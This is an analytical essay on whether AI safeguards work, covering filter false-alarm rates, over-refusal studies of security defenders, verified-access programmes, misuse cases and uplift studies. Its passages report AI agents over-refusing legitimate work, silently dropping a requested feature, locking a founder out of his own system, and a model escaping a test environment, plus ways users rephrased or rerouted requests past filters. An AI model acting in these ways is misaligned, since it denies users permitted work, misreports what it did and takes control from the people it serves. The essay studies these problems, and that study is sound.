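Here a is the share of uses that come from an attacker, s is the chance that an attacker succeeds, and ℓ is the smallest loss a success would cause. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 1% of the time, and each success does at least a billion dollars of damage, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, even though the filter could be right about almost all ordinary requests. For minor, common harms such as spam, the same error rates might be acceptable.

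Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and companies stop demanding that a model never produce a certain kind of harmful text. They want policies to state the error rate they tolerate, the uses and attackers they cover, and who reviews the mistakes. Where enforcement must be perfect, it is better to control actions than to judge text, for example by limiting whom an email assistant can write to. Controlling actions is harder when someone builds a weapon in a private laboratory, because the model's developer can't see or stop what happens there, though others sometimes can, such as a company that screens DNA orders.

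## What do the safeguards cost legitimate users?

Very few people who use a language model are planning an attack, so even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent users. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million exchanges are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (These numbers are only illustrative, though 0.05% is also the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged in a trial.) The filter then raises 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

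95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Catching all 100 malicious exchanges would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 2%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 16%. A company that suspended an account after every alarm would suspend about 53 innocent users for each guilty one.

False alarms mostly affect people whose ordinary work looks like an attack, such as security analysts. At a rate of one false alarm in 2,000 exchanges, most people would rarely see one. But 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 false alarms, and if all of them fell on 1,000 security analysts, each analyst would lose an average of five answers.

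### Measuring over-refusal

Testers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods using XSTest, which has 250 of these requests. They counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, which is quick but can miss unhelpful answers that don't use those phrases.

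A set of 250 prompts is also too small to show fine differences. When one model refused about 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% to 65%. By the rule of three, a model that refused none could have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2% on prompts of this kind. Because the prompts are meant to be confusing, the results overstate how often models refuse ordinary users.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the testing firm launched on 1 December 2026, is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, for example, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92, while a model with those two figures reversed would score 86. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026),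 the index uses versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

The weighting suits the harms that the index covers, which almost everyone condemns and which have no legitimate use. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. The firm plans to add such subjects later. For now, a hospital can't tell from a high score whether a model will handle patients' records properly, nor can a security team tell whether it will help take apart a computer virus.

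The index also tests closed models through their developers' services, which include separate filters, but runs open-weight models without any. This realistically reflects what a determined attacker could use, but it means the scores don't show which model had the better safety training.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

Security staff have to study attacks to stop them, and their questions often use the same words as an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the requests were legitimate, because the student teams were protecting working computer systems against professional attackers. The study counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question, or gave only generic advice.

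The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing off ways to break in) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the overall averages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such a word, and those requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of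 the time. One that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, which is little better than guessing. The models seem to have reacted more to a general resemblance to harmful requests than to single words.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% versus 11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of the fall may be chance, because models sometimes answer a request they refused the first time. The most likely explanation for the rest is that attackers often make the same claim, so training has taught models to treat it as a warning sign.

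All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't measure how often current models refuse defenders. More recent evidence comes mainly from complaints. David Bianco of Talos, the threat-research group at Cisco, which sells security products, calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty". *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes what happened in July 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused, and having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, but most companies would have had nothing ready.

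Bianco adds that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. That is true only if those models are about as good as the hosted ones. He thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap, and the UK AI Security Institute's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro support that view for hacking. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a replacement ready.

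Hobbyists and consultants have similar complaints. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that people who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to modify their own televisions or revive abandoned gadgets began getting refusals, warnings and account bans in autumn 2026. Most of these reports come from users' posts on Reddit, Discord and X, and Koebler openly supports the hobbyists' work. But an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, confirmed part of the story, writing that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, that the blocks were "mostly accidental", and that the company was fixing them.

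Matt Brown, a security consultant, told Koebler that he no longer wants to build his work around hosted models, because their safeguards change without warning. He has already used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. When users like him leave, the company hosting the model loses customers and can no longer notice if they misuse a model.

### Judging the task instead of the excuse

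If a model believed everyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would all make that claim. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from a company's cloud storage and delete the activity logs. The models then complied with a request for the same actions that had a different introduction.

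Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security firm Irregular, recommend that developers ignore the stated purpose and judge what the answer would do. Their framework rates a request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could help to protect a system
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

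A developer can rank tasks by how much they contribute to an attack and decide which ones the model should refuse. Checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing, and searching it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing code that exploits the flaws does much of an attacker's work, and finding vulnerable computers and running the code against them does nearly all of it. OpenAI's policy for safe completions similarly shifted its focus from the user's apparent purpose to the likely effect of the answer.

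The framework is based on experts' judgment, and the paper doesn't measure whether a model trained on it would refuse fewer defenders. An attacker can also split a task into steps that each contribute little to the attack. The framework doesn't help penetration testers who need an exploit, either. Their requests are technically identical to a criminal's, so they need a way to prove who they are.

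### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected users special access for security work. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for partner organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added more levels of access and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can examine compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. At the time, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a wide release.

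Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. It now offers three, which also cover Mythos models from Mythos 5.1 onwards. Customers don't need the programme to review code or fix known flaws, but they may need it to confirm that an exploit works or to run an authorised penetration test. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work, and declare that they have the security controls their level requires.

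Approval doesn't remove every block. In a letter to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) said it would still block ransomware development for everyone, and that approved users could report any remaining false alarms through a form.

Verification can also make the filters more accurate for everyone else. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms in the opening example came from security professionals, who then verified themselves and moved to a less restrictive service. The ordinary filter would then raise 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of its alarms would be correct instead of 1.9%. This assumes that none of the 100 malicious exchanges moved with them.

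One of the three main objections to these programmes is the loss of privacy. Applicants must identify themselves, and according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, they also had to let the company retain their data. Customers whose agreements barred Anthropic from retaining data could set up a separate workspace for security work. Data retention may be awkward for a firm that investigates break-ins, because the data it handles often belongs to its clients.

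Verification also excludes some legitimate users. Independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs for rewards can apply to Anthropic as individuals, but only for the Defense access level. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. Based on the early approvals, the newsletter suggests that applicants do best if they have published findings, given conference talks or work for a firm with customers. If this outsider's guess about the criteria is right, many of the students in the defence competition would struggle to qualify, although they were doing the work that the programme exists to support.

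An account with fewer safeguards is also worth more to a thief, and an identity check during the application can't show who is using it six months later. A dishonest employee of an approved firm would pass the check too. The provider can look for sudden changes in how someone uses an account, but it needs retained data to do so, so better protection against theft means less privacy for the account's owner.

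### Limits that users can't see

Users can rephrase a request, apply for verification or change models only if they know that a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the model's documentation that some safeguards against AI development work would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the documented methods, which included altering the prompt and steering the model's activations. AI researchers were furious, and some critics called the policy monopolistic because it affected people building competing models. Anthropic apologised and conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

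In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their research on machine learning. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company doesn't degrade Claude's answers about such research while the model is running. He acknowledged that when Anthropic trained Fable 5.2, it limited some research skills, such as writing kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips). He suggested that other complaints came from "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task.

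Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained about how Claude handled his request to build filters for race and estimated IQ. By his account, the agent appeared to agree to the race filter, then later removed it without telling him. Many people would sympathise with a refusal to build such a filter, but hiding the refusal left Kozloski with software that didn't do what he thought it did. If the agent had refused openly, he could have argued, given up or used another tool. Campbell and colleagues warn of the same danger in security work, where an agent that can't get help with one step might leave a system exposed and still report that the job is done.

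### When an agent acts against its user

A more serious case came to light in the same month. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents locked a startup founder out of his own company's AI system for more than 24 hours. Why the agents did it is a matter of interpretation.

The founder's business partner, simeon_c (2026), blames training against misuse. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, he argues that developers have trained models to resist persistent and highly skilled attempts to talk them into forbidden acts, to a degree no human could match. A model trained this way may come to treat anyone who approaches a forbidden subject as an enemy, including the person it works for. He therefore sees a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping an agent loyal to its user. He describes the effect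 as trauma and paranoia, but his argument doesn't require models to have feelings, only that a habit learned from attackers can affect how they treat other people.

Such spreading does happen in a milder form, since the models in the competition treated honest claims of authorisation as suspicious. But refusing a student is very different from locking out an owner, and one incident without a comparison can't establish the cause. The agents might have become attached to a rule of their own, as in Anthropic's account of overcaution, or pursued an assigned goal too single-mindedly. Artificial Analysis notes that in recent incidents models have pursued whatever goal they were given, often with harmful side effects. That could happen without any training against misuse.

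simeon_c proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. Testers could give agents a series of tasks that range from nearly hacking to plainly unrelated, and count how often the agents act against the user. He predicts a steep rise close to hacking. Developers could also compare versions of a model with different amounts of safety training and different filters, which would show whether the filters alone have the same effect. He suspects that they might, because a filter that is triggered ends the agent's run, but he holds this view only weakly.

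In the meantime he would remove most safeguards against hacking, including filters that stop an agent. For biology he would keep the classifiers and remove the safeguards trained into the model. He accepts that this would give unskilled attackers more help with hacking, but thinks it would also help defenders and make agents safer for their users. One of his tests for this policy is faulty. He would consider the case for removing the trained-in hacking safeguards settled if more than half of recent serious cyberattacks used closed models, but that figure would leave out the attacks that the safeguards had prevented. His advice on biology also conflicts with SecureBio's, which was to keep strong refusals inside the model in case the classifiers fail.

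hadad draws a different lesson, which is that developers should keep the refusals and change what an agent does when it refuses. The agent should stop and tell the user that it can't continue. Any further penalty, such as closing an account or, in severe cases, informing the authorities, should be the provider's decision. hadad gives the name "destructive refusals" to responses that go further, such as locking out the user or writing notes to prevent other agents from completing the task.

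The strongest reason for this rule is that outsiders can exploit destructive refusals. If an agent locks out anyone who seems to be committing a crime, an attacker only has to plant a file or send an email that makes the user look like a criminal. Switching to a weaker model has a similar flaw, because an attacker can plant text about hacking in a document to move the task to a model that is easier to deceive. Real criminals can run their agents inside an isolated system where a lockout does no damage.

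A false alarm could also be hard to reverse. hadad imagines an agent that is doing routine maintenance at a hospital when it mistakes the work for an attack and locks the medical records. The staff would plead with it to restore access, but developers have trained models to resist urgent and convincing pleas because an attacker would use them.

Stopping openly has drawbacks too. A clear refusal gives an attacker useful feedback, and an agent that stops halfway through maintenance may leave the hospital's records offline, just as if it had locked them on purpose. For long tasks, the rule should therefore also require the agent to return the system to a working state before it stops, or hand over to a person who can.

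Developers and customers can already prevent the worst cases with software permissions, without waiting for better training. Permissions can keep a manipulated assistant from emailing strangers. They can also keep an agent from changing its owner's password or access rights, so that it can't lock anyone out, whatever its reason for trying.

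## Do the safeguards reduce misuse in the real world?

A model passes a safety test when it refuses to write an email impersonating a pensioner's bank. The refusal reduces real-world harm only if fewer pensioners lose their savings, which depends on what the fraudster does next. He may give up, rephrase the request, try another company's model or write the email himself.

Refusal rates measure what a model does in a test, and the hours AISI's experts need to find a jailbreak suggest how long a safeguard might delay an attacker. The effect on harm is much harder to measure, because a prevented attack leaves no clear record. A refused request for a scam email in a company's logs could have come from a fraudster who then gave up or from a novelist who wanted it for a chapter. Total losses from fraud wouldn't settle the question either, because models have become more capable while their safeguards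 have improved.

Even an apparent success can be uncertain. In May 2026 Google reported finding a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about). Google believed an attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" this.

Each company also has a full view of only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. If misuse of ChatGPT fell, OpenAI would struggle to tell whether the offenders had stopped or moved to another platform.

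### What the companies have found

The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In one case, a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI at every stage of its operations. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't infer from them how common each kind of misuse is.

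In a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

OpenAI's recent cases involve more persuasion and fraud. In August 2026 it banned accounts in Poipet, Cambodia, that criminals had used for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America and to forge leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original work by local staff, who apparently didn't know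 who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so banning the accounts took away only one of the operation's tools.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. It draws on evidence from Gemini and from break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, so it can include attacks that used other companies' models.

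The companies find misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated detection, its enforcement staff, tips from intelligence partners, and public sources. Refusals, filters and bans then play different parts:

- Refusals work best on openly harmful requests. When Russian-speaking criminals tried to develop malware with ChatGPT, the model refused the requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use, according to IT Brew (2025).
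- Filters block requests and also alert investigators, who can then look at everything else the account has done.
- Bans cut off an account, usually after its owner has already received some help. They work poorly against stolen access. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its activity looked like theirs.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one distillation case, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was available for only the last part of the period, and because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

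### Three documented cases

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help someone create one. Because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of request, the thousands of messages all went to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

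The filter therefore seems to have reduced the help without stopping the project. That estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

A second case began when a filter blocked a request about a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The filter appears to have blocked every exchange about the application, and investigators found the platform because of it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them.

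The operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The chikungunya research continued, with Claude giving editorial help on its results, even though the filter would have scored perfectly on a refusal test.

The third case involved a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude, so the ban doesn't prevent the group from using it.

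In two further biological cases, involving toxins and venoms, the filter let most of the work through by design. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably detect such users' intentions, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

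### Measuring how much a model helps

A safeguard can prevent only as much harm as the model would have added. Uplift studies estimate that added harm by comparing people who use a model with people who don't.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

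Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

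So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. It would have needed over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because much of the difficulty was in the manual work.

Novices gained far more from using models on tasks they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate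 as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

The models in this study had safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. Companies deliberately allow much dual-use biology, so this doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards failed. Both studies used models from 2025, which were weaker than today's and had less developed filters.

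Neither study isolates the effect of the safeguards. That would require comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with a guarded model and one with an unguarded model. If their success rates were 10%, 15% and 30%, the unguarded model would have added 20 percentage points and the guarded model 5, so the safeguards would have removed three quarters of the uplift.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic estimates uplift from its own cases by judging how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. In one case, a criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This case suggests a large effect, but there is no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the criminal would have managed without AI.

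### An attack that needs no skilled attacker

The user's skill matters much less when a model can carry out an attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. This network had no planted way in, unlike an easier one that AISI used in April. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI reported in April that the best model at the time had finished the easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

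AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no people or AI agents responding to the intrusion. One of Windows' security features was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was also small and didn't use cloud services. But AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

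The result matters because attackers might face few other obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. If so, the refusals, filters and identity checks around the model have to stop people who lack both the skill and the money to mount such an attack themselves.

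The length of the attack gives a provider some advantage, because a monitor that detects it at any point can end it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. The provider loses this advantage when the attacker runs the model on their own computers.

### Moving to another model

A safeguard on one model denies an attacker only the advantage that model has over his best alternative. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers increasingly used several models. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a researcher in China used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network.

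AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with a longer gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The open models were also cheaper, and their safeguards hardly impeded the tests.

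AISI cautioned that these figures couldn't predict how soon open models would match the large advances closed models made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, has since matched a closed model from June, a gap of about four months. If open models also take 4 to 7 months to match GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, people could download a model with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027.

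A few months is enough time to install updates and fix newly discovered flaws, but probably not to replace old equipment throughout a hospital or power company. The delay is most useful to defenders who can use the strongest closed models during it, and they lose some of that time when a filter wrongly refuses their requests. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap may be different in biology, where preparing a defence can take much longer than updating software.

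### Who is deterred?

Critics such as Bianco think that refusals mainly burden honest users, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The reseller, the criminals who used stolen keys and the GAO audit all support this view. These examples show that persistent people can get around safeguards, but not how many offenders are that persistent.

The opposing view is that most offenders are unskilled and give up easily. Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, and that its safeguards would probably stop them. The criminals whose malware requests were refused fit this description, but they kept working on their tools until OpenAI banned them. The laboratory trial is harder to interpret. About 95% of the novices with unguarded models failed to complete the core tasks, so a small obstacle might stop most of the rest, but safeguards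 against novices prevent little harm if nearly all of them fail anyway.

Unskilled hackers can now be dangerous. Anthropic concluded from its 832 banned accounts that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI tools rather than by their technical skill. Refusals most hinder unskilled hackers who depend on a model for nearly everything, which is a good reason to keep safeguards that a professional could get around, as long as the unskilled hackers can't turn to an equally capable model. The share of offenders who are unskilled can't be estimated from these accounts, however, because they include only people whom Anthropic caught.

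Companies could test the deterrence claim with their own logs. They could count how many users stop after a refusal, how many try again, and how many return under another account, then compare the figures before and after changing a filter. Anthropic could make this comparison for August 2026, when it greatly reduced its biology blocks. Someone would still have to judge which blocked users meant harm, and the logs wouldn't show who had moved to another company's model.
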